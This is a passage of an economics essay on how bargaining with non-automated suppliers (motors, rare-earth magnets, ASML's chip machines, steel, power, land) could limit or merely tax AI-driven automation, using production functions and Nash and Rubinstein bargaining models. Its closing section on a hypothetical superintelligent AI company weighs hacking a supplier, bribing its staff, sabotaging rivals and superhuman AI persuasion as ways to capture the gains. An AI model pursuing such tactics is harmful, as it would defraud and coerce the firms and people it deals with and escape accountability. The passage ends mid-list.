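# Bargaining with non-automated suppliers as a limit on economy-wide automation

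## What automated firms still buy from others

Automation advances unevenly, so a firm may automate nearly all of its own work and still depend on people, because it buys materials, parts, machines, energy and land from other firms whose work people still do. Two older bodies of economic theory address this dependence. One concerns how far a scarce input limits the output of those who need it, and the other concerns how a buyer and a seller divide the gain from a deal. Progress in AI has made both relevant to a new question, whether suppliers that still rely on people would slow the automation of a whole economy or only collect a larger part of its profits.

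An *automated firm* is one whose own production needs almost no human labour. A *non-automated supplier* sells inputs to automated firms and still needs people to make them. *Full automation* is a much more demanding state, in which every input that further growth requires, including machines and materials, can be produced without human labour. The essay *You are not a horse* uses a cup of coffee to show how far one automated firm is from full automation. The coffee depends on the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and whoever built the truck, and the essay calls the sum of their work "embodied labor". A café that automates the barista still depends on the work of all the others.

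### A robot factory and its purchases

A firm that made 100,000 humanoid robots a year in a plant with almost no workers would still buy motors, chips, steel and electricity, and it would need land for the plant.

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, is the nearest real counterpart to a fully automated firm. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes servo motor plants where robots fetch parts and assemble, test and pack the motors. In separate factories that machine parts for FANUC's robots and other products, robot cells can run unattended for long hours, including nights and weekends. In other plants, workers and collaborative robots jointly assemble heavy parts. Yet FANUC buys raw materials, electronic components, mechanical parts and factory equipment, and it outsources machining and assembly to about 1,100 suppliers.

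Economists sort such purchases by how long they last. *Intermediate inputs* go into the product or are used up in making it, like the steel, chips, motors and electricity used to make robots. *Capital goods*, such as machine tools and factory buildings, last for years. Land is in neither group because nobody produces it. A shortage of motors stops robot production this month, while a shortage of machine tools stops production from expanding next year. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses two sets of US government tables that cover both kinds of purchase. The first records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and the second records the equipment and structures each industry holds.

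**Motors.** Actuators, which combine a motor with gearing, move a robot's joints. They account for 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*. Many firms make motors, and FANUC's plants suggest that human labour need not limit motor assembly for long. The bottleneck is further up the supply chain. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, count six planetary reducers (gears that trade a motor's speed for force) in a typical humanoid, against world output of about 3 million a year. The imagined factory would need 600,000 a year, a fifth of that output.

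The motors also need magnets. Each robot uses 2 to 4.5 kg of them, according to Alden in *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*, so this factory would need 200 to 450 tonnes a year. The magnets contain small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to help them withstand heat. Hardly anyone produces these two metals outside China's sphere of influence, and China controls their export. In April 2025 Elon Musk told investors that the controls had disrupted production of Tesla's Optimus robot, whose arm motors use magnets that needed an export licence, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk worries Chinese companies will fill out the world's top 10* (2025). The rules keep changing. In November 2026 Beijing extended a pause on rare earth export curbs by two months, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*. Three weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *China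 robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* that advanced legged robots and robot joints would require licences from 29 December.

A handful of firms control the supply of chips. Nvidia sells around 92% of the accelerators that run chatbots and depends in turn on SK Hynix, TSMC and ASML, according to OODA Loop's *How the AI Boom Created the Most Valuable Monopolies in History*. ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Gizmodo notes that these machines have no substitute, though how much bargaining power this gives ASML is disputed. People still build and maintain this equipment, and their accumulated knowledge would be the hardest thing to replace. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has to rediscover all of ASML's progress before it can make more chips.

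Steel mills in many countries sell much the same product, so no single owner can block the robot maker. People still work the mines and furnaces, so producing more steel in the short run requires more shifts or more hiring.

**Electricity.** A local utility often owns the only connection. Power stations employ few people relative to their output, and the slow part of expanding supply is building more of them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models how the US economy might grow once robots can do all its work. In its model, electricity and other utilities take 4.1 years to double their output if robot labour is free, and only slightly longer, 4.3 years, at a realistic labour cost. Running all existing equipment around the clock cuts the time to 2.4 years.

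**Land.** At the floor density that Denain and Rivière estimate, the factory needs about 1.1 million square feet. The supply of land depends on the owner's consent, and usually a planning authority's, rather than on human labour.

Of the five inputs, labour clearly limits the supply of steel, limits the supply of chips mainly through the need for expertise, and has little to do with land or the Chinese licence. A supplier's dependence on people is one of several sources of delay, and automating the supplier would not remove the others.

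### Automating a task and obtaining an input

A step in the robot factory that still needs a person, such as threading soft cables through an arm, is an unautomated *task*. The firm's engineers can redesign the arm, or install a better machine as soon as one exists, without another company's approval. Until then, the firm pays a worker, who may bargain over the wage. But when another firm owns an *input*, such as the motor, the robot maker can get it only under a contract, at a price the seller accepts, however capable its own machines are.

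Whether work is a task or an input depends on ownership, not technology. Motor assembly is a task for FANUC, which makes its own servo motors, but an input for a robot maker that buys its motors.

Much of the economics of automation concerns tasks. Growiec, in *Automation, Partial and Full*, shows that automating some steps of a complex job raises the demand for human work in the remaining ones, which then hold back growth until machines can do them too. *GATE* (2025), a model of the growth effects of AI, uses a single number, constant over time, to represent how human and AI labour depend on each other. Its documentation notes that the model omits any such dependence between goods that are easy to automate and goods that are hard to automate. Economists can use a model of tasks to estimate how long a step will need people, but such a model doesn't include sellers who could ask for a higher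 price.

### The terms of a deal

Motors and chips are *complementary inputs*. A robot needs both, so the more chips the robot maker has, the more an extra motor is worth to it. *Substitutes* are inputs that can replace each other. Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, can replace the usual kind in most joints, but Alden reports that the motors then need to be about 30% heavier for the same turning force, and that the replacement works badly in hands. Substitution is a matter of degree, and the *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input replaces another. When it is below one, a scarce input can limit total output no matter how plentiful the others become.

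Suppose a robot sells for $30,000, its parts and assembly cost $20,000 excluding the motors, and a set of motors costs the supplier $4,000 to make. The motors are then worth up to $10,000 to the robot maker. If neither side has another trading partner, a deal creates a *surplus* of $6,000, their combined gain compared with no deal. Any price between $4,000 and $10,000 leaves both better off.

If a rival offers equally good motors at $7,000, the robot maker's *outside option*, the best it can do if it leaves the negotiation, is worth $3,000 per robot. The surplus from dealing with the first supplier shrinks to $3,000, and that supplier can no longer charge more than $7,000, even though its motors and costs haven't changed.

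If the two settle on $5,000, the supplier earns a *markup* of $1,000, which is the price minus the cost of producing one more unit. A supplier can also earn a high income without power over prices. When steel demand jumps and no mill can expand quickly, every mill earns extra income, called a *scarcity rent*, even if it is one of hundreds and takes the market price.

### Capacity, price and agreement

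Suppliers can hold back the robot maker by having too little capacity, charging more, or failing to reach a deal with it. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone.

The first limit is capacity, which can hold back production even when the supplier is willing to sell at the agreed price. The motor supplier has signed a contract at $5,000 a set and would sell 100,000 sets a year, but its plant can make only 60,000. The robot maker can therefore build only 60,000 robots a year until new production lines open. Denain and Rivière estimate that the wait for a new factory is 6 to 9 months at best in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

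A supplier's prices can rise without delaying orders or slowing automation. If steel mills have to pay overtime and outbid other employers for workers to deliver every tonne on time, the cost of steel and steel parts might rise by $2,000 per robot. With motors at $5,000, the robot maker's profit would fall from $5,000 to $3,000 per robot, but it would still build 100,000 robots. The lost profit would go to the mills and their workers.

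Even a much larger price increase might change little if buyers want robots badly enough. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. At $36,000, it would take about seven weeks. The calculation assumes the robot can do a person's job, but Denain and Rivière observe that most of today's humanoids can do little useful work. Until that changes, buyers have far less reason to tolerate higher prices.

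Finally, the parties can fail to agree even when nothing is scarce. For example, a motor supplier with no rival and idle production lines might ask $9,500 a set while the robot maker offers $5,000, and each might wait for the other to give in. No motors ship in the meantime, although either price would leave both better off than no deal. If the robot maker had accepted $9,500 on the first day, the supplier would have taken most of the surplus without delaying automation. A supplier's ability to take a large share therefore does not prove that it can cause delay.

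The magnet licences show how hard it can be to tell from the factory floor why parts are missing. An assembly line runs short of magnets whether a refinery is at capacity or an official has not signed a licence, but a bigger refinery would help only in the first case.

### Holdout and hold-up

*Holdout* means refusing or delaying a deal that needs one's consent, in order to get a larger share of the gains. Suppose the robot maker can expand only onto a neighbouring field, which is worth $1 million as farmland. The expansion is worth $50 million, so the field's owner turns down $3 million in the hope of getting $20 million.

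*Hold-up* means demanding better terms after the other party has made an investment it cannot recover elsewhere. Suppose a robot maker designs its joints around one supplier's motor and spends $40 million on tooling that fits no other. The supplier then raises the motor's price from $5,000 to $7,000. Firms accept this risk because tailored parts work better. In Acemoglu and Tahbaz-Salehi's model in *Firms, Failures, and Fluctuations*, customised relations with suppliers raise productivity, and the two sides bargain over how to divide the resulting surplus.

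The two kinds of leverage differ in whether they depend on what the robot maker has already spent. If it had spent nothing yet, the motor supplier would lose its new leverage, because the robot maker could still design for another motor. The landowner would be just as strong as before. One person can have both kinds, as when a landowner waits to bargain until the factory stands on the plots around the field.

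Holdout and hold-up also affect timing differently. Holdout works through delay or the threat of delay. After a hold-up, the robot maker may pay the extra $2,000 and keep producing. The damage comes earlier, if the robot maker foresees the demand and so never buys the tooling.

### Why the question arises now

AI may automate office work and some factories well before it automates mines, chip plants and construction sites. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Robots are at a much earlier stage. The world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, and reaching 10 million a year with today's methods would take about 40,000 construction workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

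During such a gap, firms rich in machine intelligence would still need things that other people own. Forethought offers a thought experiment in which American AI systems direct German workers in German factories. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gain. If several AI companies competed, most of it might go to the German owners, because their factories would be scarcer than the AI.

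Economists and forecasters disagree about what would follow. Some expect the slow parts of the economy to hold back the rest. A *weak link* is a task or sector whose slow improvement limits the output of everything that depends on it. Jones and Tonetti (2026) conclude in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that weak links "tame the growth explosion", as the paper's subtitle puts it. In a March 2026 revision, they estimate that the productivity of capital at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so the work still done by people falls further behind.

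The opposite expectation is that automated firms will *bypass* their suppliers. They could make the input themselves, buy it elsewhere or redesign the product, and automated industry might eventually make everything it needs. Binder argues that a fully automated economy could double its output in roughly a year (its *doubling time*). If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The argument assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task and that whoever controls it lets them.

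Bargaining puts the second assumption in doubt, but models of rapid growth can leave it unexamined. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, a single planner decides how much each sector produces and invests. The model includes delays from limited capacity, since factories take time to build and power stations delay the rest, but it has no suppliers who can refuse to sell.

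## How scarce supplies limit output and raise prices

Scarcity can limit what automated firms produce, and make their suppliers rich, even if nobody bargains. Suppose hundreds of competing plants sell motors to hundreds of robot makers, so every firm is a *price taker*, meaning it cannot influence the market price and decides only how much to buy or sell. The effect of a motor shortage then depends mostly on how easily robot makers can make do with fewer motors and how much more the plants produce when the price rises.

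### The output ceiling

Economists often describe this kind of dependence with a *constant-elasticity production function*. Let X be the input that automated firms make themselves, M the input they buy from non-automated suppliers, and Y the output they get by combining the two:

Y = (aX^r + bM^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights a and b add up to one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0.5, when the price of M rises 10% relative to X, firms use about 5% less M relative to X. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use this type of function to combine the tasks in an economy, and generally set σ below one because they regard tasks as complements.

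When σ is below one, r is negative, so the term aX^r shrinks towards zero as X grows. Output approaches b^(1/r) × M and can't go higher, however large X becomes. With σ = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the function simplifies to

Y = 1/(0.8/X + 0.2/M)

With M fixed at 1, output is 1 when X is also 1. Raising X tenfold increases output to 1/(0.08 + 0.2), or about 3.6. Raising it another tenfold increases output to only 4.8, and no amount of X can get it past 5, because the term 0.2/M stays at 0.2. Jones and Tonetti build the same property into their growth model. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive.

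The supplier's price follows from the same function. A price-taking robot maker keeps buying motors until one more adds only as much to output as it costs, so the price equals the extra output from the last unit:

p = b(Y/M)^(1/σ)

In the numerical case, the price is 0.2 × Y². When X grows tenfold, the price rises from 0.2 to about 2.55, a 12.8-fold increase. The supplier sells the same quantity, but its share of all income rises from 20% to about 71%.

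When the owners of X expand its supply tenfold, its price falls from 0.80 to 0.10, so their total income rises only from 0.80 to 1.02. Their income peaks at 1.25 when X is 4 and falls to 0.18 when X reaches 100. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes the same effect with oases in a desert. Each owner who digs a new oasis gains, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

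When the supply of X grows slightly, the supplier's gain on M comes from an exactly equal loss on the existing units of X. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) proves this for machines that replace workers one for one, and the proof carries over to X and M. The added X earns what it adds to output, and the price changes it causes only transfer income. The high price of M therefore doesn't reduce output. Output is lower than it would be with plentiful motors because there is still only one unit of M.

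Firms would also stop well short of the ceiling unless X were almost free. They would go from 1 to 10 units of X only if the cost per unit fell from 0.80 to about 0.10. If it fell only to 0.40, they would stop at about 3 units, and output would be 2.2.

### When the buyer can substitute

The ceiling on output disappears when the elasticity is above one. At σ = 2, with the same weights, the function becomes Y = (0.8√X + 0.2√M)². Increasing X tenfold then raises output about 7.5-fold, and even with no M, the firms could produce 0.64 units of output from every unit of X. The supplier's share of income falls to 7%, but the price of a motor still rises 2.7-fold because each motor is combined with more of the other inputs. A sharp price rise is therefore weak evidence that an input is about to cap output.

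With M fixed at 1 and X raised from 1 to 10, the results for four elasticities are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Price of M | Supplier's share of income | Output ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 8.5-fold | 99.6% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 12.8-fold | 71% | 5 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3-fold | 20% | none |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.7-fold | 7% | none |

Forecasts can depend heavily on this elasticity. *Comment on Barnett 2025* summarises an estimate of how much output would rise if the remote workforce grew 1,000-fold, where remote tasks make up about 34% of all tasks. Output rises 300-fold with an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. The function above gives both the 300 and the 1.5 when remote work has a weight of 0.34, so the difference between them comes entirely from the elasticity.

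The best evidence on the elasticity of substitution concerns capital and labour. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. That makes low elasticities plausible for an economy where people still do some of the work, but it is weak evidence about motors, steel or chips. The elasticity for a single input also depends on how long buyers have to adjust. A robot joint built this month needs the motor it was designed for, but engineers could design next year's joint to use a different one.

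### How supply responds

So far M has been fixed, which is realistic for a few weeks or months. Over time, a price 12.8 times as high would bring in a great deal of new supply. The *elasticity of supply* is the percentage by which suppliers expand output when the price rises by 1%. It is low in the short run, when suppliers can only add shifts and run old machines harder, and much higher in the long run, because they can build plants and train people.

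Take the case with σ = 0.5 again, raise X tenfold, and let M respond:

| Elasticity of supply | M | Price of M | Output | Supplier's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.8-fold | 3.6 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 11-fold | 4.2 | 66% |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9-fold | 7.6 | 39% |
| unlimited | 10 | unchanged | 10 | 20% |

An elasticity of 0.1, which might describe mills that can only add overtime, barely raises output. At an elasticity of 1, output exceeds the old ceiling of 5, because the ceiling is five times M and M has grown. In the last row, suppliers can expand without limit at constant cost, so the supplied input no longer constrains output.

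Until supply catches up, suppliers earn a scarcity rent, which attracts the investment that eventually eliminates it. With the price at 12.8 times its old level, building another motor plant is very profitable. Each price-taking owner ignores how a new plant affects the price others receive, so owners keep building as long as the price covers their costs, including an ordinary return on investment. If X stays at 10, doubling M lowers the price to 7.7 times its old level, doubling it again lowers the price to 3.7 times, and the rent disappears when M reaches 10.

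How long this takes depends largely on construction, which is much faster in China than in most Western countries. The rent also persists if demand keeps growing faster than supply. If M grows tenfold but X has grown another tenfold by then, the two inputs are back in the same proportion, and the price is again 12.8 times its original level.

Korinek and Suh model the full course of such a rent for compute, the processing power that AI runs on. A leap in AI suddenly makes a group of tasks automatable, but firms have no compute for them yet. Compute at first earns as much as the workers it replaces, so all new investment goes into it. Once there is enough to replace everyone in those tasks, its return falls steeply until it matches the return on other capital. Korinek and Suh add that this adjustment may take a long time. Their model leaves out the market power of chip makers, who might charge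 a markup even after the shortage ends.

The rent on a scarce input can also fade without new capacity if each unit produces more. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, simulates two versions of a fixed supply of compute. In one, better technology raises the output of each chip while demand for the final product stays the same, and the rent on compute falls from 64 to almost nothing, in the model's units. In the other, the chips strictly cap the industry's output, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. A fixed supply of chips therefore earns a lasting rent only while the cap on output binds.

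### Land and ores

Competition from new motor plants eventually eliminates the rent on motors, but the supply of land can't be increased. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore distinguish between *reproducible* factors of production, which an economy can make more of, and *non-reproducible* ones. If machines can do all human work and the economy can produce both machines and ordinary capital cheaply enough, accumulating more of both is enough to make output grow exponentially, even without further inventions. If production also needs land or some other resource in fixed supply, that resource eventually limits growth, and its owners then absorb all the rents.

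A scarce input can limit output even when there is no technical ceiling. Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, which they call minerals or matter, with a 10% share of output and an elasticity of substitution of one. In this version, more machines always mean more output, but each additional machine has less material to work with and adds less than the one before, until another is not worth building. The same happens in the earlier example at σ = 1, where firms stop at 32 units of X and an output of 16 if a unit of X costs 0.40. At σ = 2 they would never stop at that cost, because another unit of X always adds more than 0.64.

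Better technology can postpone or lift the limit by producing more from each hectare. Korinek and Stiglitz reason that if land is the binding constraint and is hard to replace with other inputs, its rising share of income makes land-saving inventions the most rewarding kind. In the long run, the pace of those inventions then determines how fast the economy grows.

There is little evidence about when this limit would arrive. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu object that people who expect fixed resources to stop growth soon after automation have not calculated how much growth those resources would still allow, which seems a fair criticism. Land itself is not scarce today. Trammell points out that the price of the median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A robot maker is more likely to run short of sites with a grid connection and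 a building permit, and more of those can be created, though slowly.

The supply of ore is easier to expand than that of land but harder than that of motors. The amount of copper in the ground is fixed, but mining companies can dig faster and open new deposits. So for years or decades, copper may behave like an input that can be reproduced but takes a long time to build, and only later like land.

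Automation can lower land rents as well as raise them. In Song's model, consumers divide their money between automated goods and a good in fixed supply, such as land. If cheaper robots and software lead them to spend less on automated goods in total, they spend the savings on land, which raises rents. If they buy so much more that their total spending on automated goods rises, land rents fall.

### The 1/(1−x) rule

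A popular rule of thumb is that automating a share x of the economy can raise output at most 1/(1−x)-fold, which gives the ceiling of 5 in the main example, where x = 0.8. The blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) applies the rule to the software industry, which it estimates at 2% of GDP, so automating all of it could raise GDP by only 2%. The post estimates that cognitive work makes up at least 30% of GDP. If the share is 30%, automating it could raise GDP at most 1.43-fold. Balsinde (2026), summarising a Princeton seminar on Jones and Tonetti's work, also reports a gain of about 2% from infinitely productive software.

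The arithmetic is right, but "at most" depends on the elasticity. If the supply of everything outside the automated share stays fixed, the ceiling is

(1−x)^(−σ/(1−σ))

and this equals 1/(1−x) only when σ is exactly 0.5. For cognitive work, with x = 0.3, the largest possible gain is 13% at an elasticity of 0.25 and 43% at 0.5. At 0.8 output could rise 4.2-fold, and from one upwards there is no ceiling. The estimate for software is much less sensitive. Even at 0.8 the gain is only about 8%.

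The rule also follows from the quite different assumptions that tasks can't replace each other at all and that workers can move freely between them. If machines take over nine-tenths of the hours a product requires, people can put all their time into the remaining tenth and make ten times as many units. Binder's argument about an economy with one task in 20 left for people is this version of the rule, with x = 0.95.

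If workers can move between tasks and tasks can also partly replace each other, the rule sets the ceiling too low. Moving everyone into the remaining tasks multiplies the labour available there by 1/(1−x), and the ceiling rises by the same factor. With x = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 25 rather than 5. Korinek and Suh's production function includes this movement of workers, as does the one in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). In both, output stays finite however much capital there is, if the elasticity is below one and people still have some tasks to do.

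The rule needs two more assumptions that seem doubtful for advanced AI. The first is that automation leaves productivity in the rest of the economy unchanged. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* concedes that AI could raise output by more if it also produced ideas that other industries can use. The second is that the economy keeps making roughly the same mix of things. A robot maker that expands tenfold needs much more steel but not ten times as many dentists. If growth concentrates in industries that buy little from the slow parts of the economy, those parts limit growth less than their share of GDP suggests.

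For small improvements, a more robust result is Hulten's theorem, which holds that a 1% productivity gain in a sector raises total output by 1% times the ratio of the sector's sales to GDP. A 1% gain in a sector with sales worth 5% of GDP would add 0.05%. Applying the theorem doesn't require knowing who supplies whom. *How Automation that Substitutes for Labor Affects Production Networks* (Jackson and Kanik, 2019) extends the theorem to automation, but it becomes unreliable for big changes because automation changes wages and spending along the way.

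### Falling wages and suppliers' own automation

Suppliers may have a reason to stay non-automated if automation elsewhere lowers wages. A steel mill that pays its workers $30 an hour would automate if robots could replace them for the equivalent of $25 an hour. But if other firms automate first, and the people they lay off push the going wage down to $22, the mill would keep its workers.

Jackson and Kanik derive this effect in a model of a production network, where many sectors buy from each other in perfectly competitive markets. Some tasks need labour that machines can't replace. For the others, firms choose whatever is cheapest, whether that is workers, a product such as robots or software, or any mix of the two. The number of workers is fixed, so wages adjust until everyone has a job.

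Falling wages slow the switch from workers to machines. If wages were fixed, every firm would switch as soon as machines became cheaper. In one two-sector example, automation begins when machine productivity reaches 2, but the last replaceable worker leaves the task only when it reaches about 3.5, a further improvement of 73%. Over that range, the wage of replaceable workers falls from 0.50 to 0.29, while the wage of workers whom machines can't replace rises from 0.50 to 0.87. After that, both wages rise as machines improve further.

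Another of Jackson and Kanik's examples comes closest to the situation of a supplier. Two tasks can be automated, each by its own technology, and one technology matures first. As it displaces workers, the wage falls. To take over its task completely, the other technology then has to be more productive than the first one was. If the two tasks and the remaining low-skilled work have equal weight in production, it has to be twice as productive. Jackson and Kanik place both tasks in the same industry, but the tasks are connected through the wage, so the same effect could arise between a steel mill and a warehouse that hire in the same labour market. In a later version of the paper, they stress that employment effects reach well beyond the supply chains that adopt the new technology.

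The size of the effect depends on how much other industries need the displaced workers. When they have few alternatives, their wages fall further and automation takes longer than when demand elsewhere holds their wages up.

Cheap labour gives a steel mill less reason to buy robots, but it also makes it easier for the mill to hire, add shifts and produce more steel for the automated firm waiting for it. In the earlier example, M could grow faster for a while because the supplier remains non-automated. The drawback comes later, when the mill runs out of people to hire and has not yet automated their work.

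Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites research from more than a dozen countries which found that wages tend to be lower where unemployment is higher. But lower wages probably delay automation rather than prevent it. According to *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), if tasks are sufficiently complementary, wages eventually stagnate because workers' gains from more productive machines cancel out their losses from crowding into fewer tasks. If robots keep getting cheaper, they will cost less than workers even at that stagnant wage.

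The effect also requires that displaced workers can do the suppliers' jobs. Laid-off office staff may well lower pay in warehouses, and perhaps eventually in steel mills. But they would hardly lower the pay of the engineers who assemble ASML's lithography machines, so ASML would have as much reason to automate as before.

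## How a buyer and an indispensable supplier divide the gains

When hundreds of motor plants sell to hundreds of robot makers, competition sets the price. But when the only maker of a machine deals with the one company that badly needs it, they could settle on any price in a range that both would accept. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists long thought that where the price fell in that range depended on a vague "bargaining ability". Two models, published in 1950 and 1982, replaced that idea with formulas.

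### Splitting the surplus

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. He set three conditions for the deal they should expect to make. First, no other available deal is better for both. Second, if their situations are symmetric, they gain equally. Third, if they would choose a deal from a list, they would still choose it if some of the other deals were unavailable. Only the deal with the largest product of the two gains meets all three conditions. Each person's gain is measured from their *fallback*, meaning what they have without a deal.

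Suppose a deal is worth 100, the buyer's fallback is 40 and the supplier's is 25. The surplus is then 35. Giving the buyer 20 of it and the supplier 15 makes the product 300, while an equal split of 17.5 each makes it 306.25, the maximum. The buyer ends up with 57.5 and the supplier with 42.5. In general, with V for the value of the deal and d for each fallback,

buyer's total = d_buyer + (V − d_buyer − d_supplier)/2

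A supplier can therefore gain as much by weakening the buyer's fallback as by improving its own. The supplier's total rises to 47.5 if its own fallback rises by 10 or if the buyer's falls by 10.

The equal split holds when both parties value each extra dollar about equally. A small supplier that might go bankrupt without the deal would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its gain, Nash's rule gives it a third of the surplus instead of half.

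### The cost of waiting

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes the haggling that Nash's formula leaves out. The two sides take turns making offers, and each refusal delays any agreement by a round. Each side has a *discount factor* δ, the value today of one dollar received a round later, so a more patient side has a higher δ.

Let x be the first side's share of the surplus when it makes the offer, and y the second side's share when it does. The first side has to offer just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − x = δ2 × y. The same reasoning on the second side's turn gives 1 − y = δ1 × x. Solving the two equations gives the proposer's share:

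x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

| Proposer's δ | Responder's δ | Proposer's share | Responder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 27% | 73% |

The less patient side gets a smaller share of the surplus. If both sides are equally patient, the proposer gets slightly more, but this advantage disappears as the bargaining rounds get shorter. The shares then depend only on how fast each side loses value by waiting. If the buyer loses 3% of the value for each month of waiting and the supplier loses 1%, the buyer gets a quarter of the surplus.

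An automated firm would be in a weak bargaining position if its supplier's owners could not invest in the automated economy. If the firm's capital could double in a year, as Binder estimates for a fully automated economy, it would forgo a continuous return of about 69% a year by waiting. A supplier that discounts the future at an ordinary 7% would then take about 91% of the surplus. But if the supplier's owners can also invest in robot factories, they forgo the same return by waiting, and the two sides split the surplus about equally.

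The split also depends on the kind of losses that waiting causes. If each side loses a fixed sum per month, for example on idle plants, the side losing less takes nearly all the gains, even if the difference is tiny. That prediction shouldn't be taken literally, but it suggests that a robot maker with an expensive factory standing idle is in a weak position against a supplier with other customers.

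A fast-growing buyer could also be more patient than these figures imply. Forethought imagines that the United States produces more than half of world output after developing advanced AI, and that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If output doubles at least once a year, the United States would soon recover, so it might accept the loss to gain lasting dominance over its rivals. A buyer with that goal cares more about whether its rivals fall behind than about its own delay.

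### When an outside option changes the split

People settle because waiting is costly or because the talks might collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that both motives lead to Nash's solution when the pressure to settle is slight. The right fallback to put in the formula differs, however, and the 1989 survey sets out the rules. Applied to the deal worth 100, with equally patient parties, they give:

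| What the 40 and 25 represent | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what each earns while the talks continue | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| What each gets if an outside event ends the talks, when that risk is the main pressure to settle | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| What each could get by walking away, with no income during the talks | 50 | 50 |

The last row concerns outside options in the strict sense. A buyer who can expect 50 by staying would not leave for 40, so the supplier can ignore the threat to leave. An outside option changes the split only when it is worth more than its holder would get without it, and then the holder gets exactly that amount. If the buyer's option were worth 60, the buyer would get 60 and the supplier 40.

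The same rule applies to the motors that cost $4,000 to make and are worth $10,000 to the robot maker. If there is no rival supplier and both sides are equally patient, the price is $7,000. A rival's firm offer of $7,000 doesn't change the price, but an offer of $6,000 lowers it to $6,000. Using the $6,000 offer as the fallback in Nash's formula would give a price of $5,000, which overstates the offer's value to the robot maker.

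The rule is somewhat fragile. It assumes that a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. If a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, as in a telephone negotiation, "final" offers may be believable and the model no longer has a single solution. Binmore and colleagues also worried that a somewhat different model, by Harsanyi and Selten, leads to strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

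### The dispute over ASML

In 2025, Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, debated how much ASML could demand from an AI company. They imagined a company, OpenBrain, that builds superintelligent AI first, about six months ahead of its closest rival.

Davidson argued that OpenBrain could expand much faster with the knowledge and machines of existing companies, but that those companies might demand a large share of the value. ASML might be in an especially strong position because it has a monopoly and could wait six months and deal with OpenBrain's rival instead. If OpenBrain tried to overtake ASML on its own, the rival could team up with ASML and narrow OpenBrain's lead.

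Kokotajlo replied that OpenBrain could work around ASML. It might buy the company, or pay ASML's suppliers enormous sums to supply OpenBrain instead and build its own machines in less than six months. It might also hack ASML for its data or bribe employees to change sides. Kokotajlo thinks ASML is close to the hardest case because the markets for robots, manufacturing and raw materials are less monopolistic.

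Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the trickiest cases but doubted that hacking would work, because such companies keep their secrets offline and in people's heads. Going to ASML's suppliers would still take many months, since its factories contain years of their output.

Waiting for the rival is ASML's outside option. If OpenBrain and ASML would split 100 evenly anyway, and the rival would pay ASML 50 in six months, the option does not change the split. It protects ASML only if OpenBrain offers well below 50. ASML's threat to wait is stronger if the talks could collapse for good, because OpenBrain would then lose its lead as well as the machines. Suppose losing the lead would leave OpenBrain 40 worse off than today, while ASML would get 40 from the rival. Nash's formula then gives ASML 90 and OpenBrain 10.

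Most of Kokotajlo's workarounds improve OpenBrain's options if negotiations fail, but buying ASML would itself require a deal with ASML's shareholders. If they understood what the monopoly was worth to OpenBrain, they could ask for that value in the share price, so a takeover might only change who receives the money.

Four assumptions separate the two positions:

- **The length of the lead.** Waiting is useful to ASML only if the rival catches up. Davidson conceded that if OpenBrain could hold others back for years, for example by sabotage, ASML would lose this option, and called it Kokotajlo's strongest argument.
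- **The time needed to replace ASML.** Kokotajlo expected less than six months and Davidson many months. Neither gave a detailed estimate.
- **The AI's skill at persuasion and strategy.** Davidson accepted that an AI with superhuman persuasion would be more likely to take all the gains.
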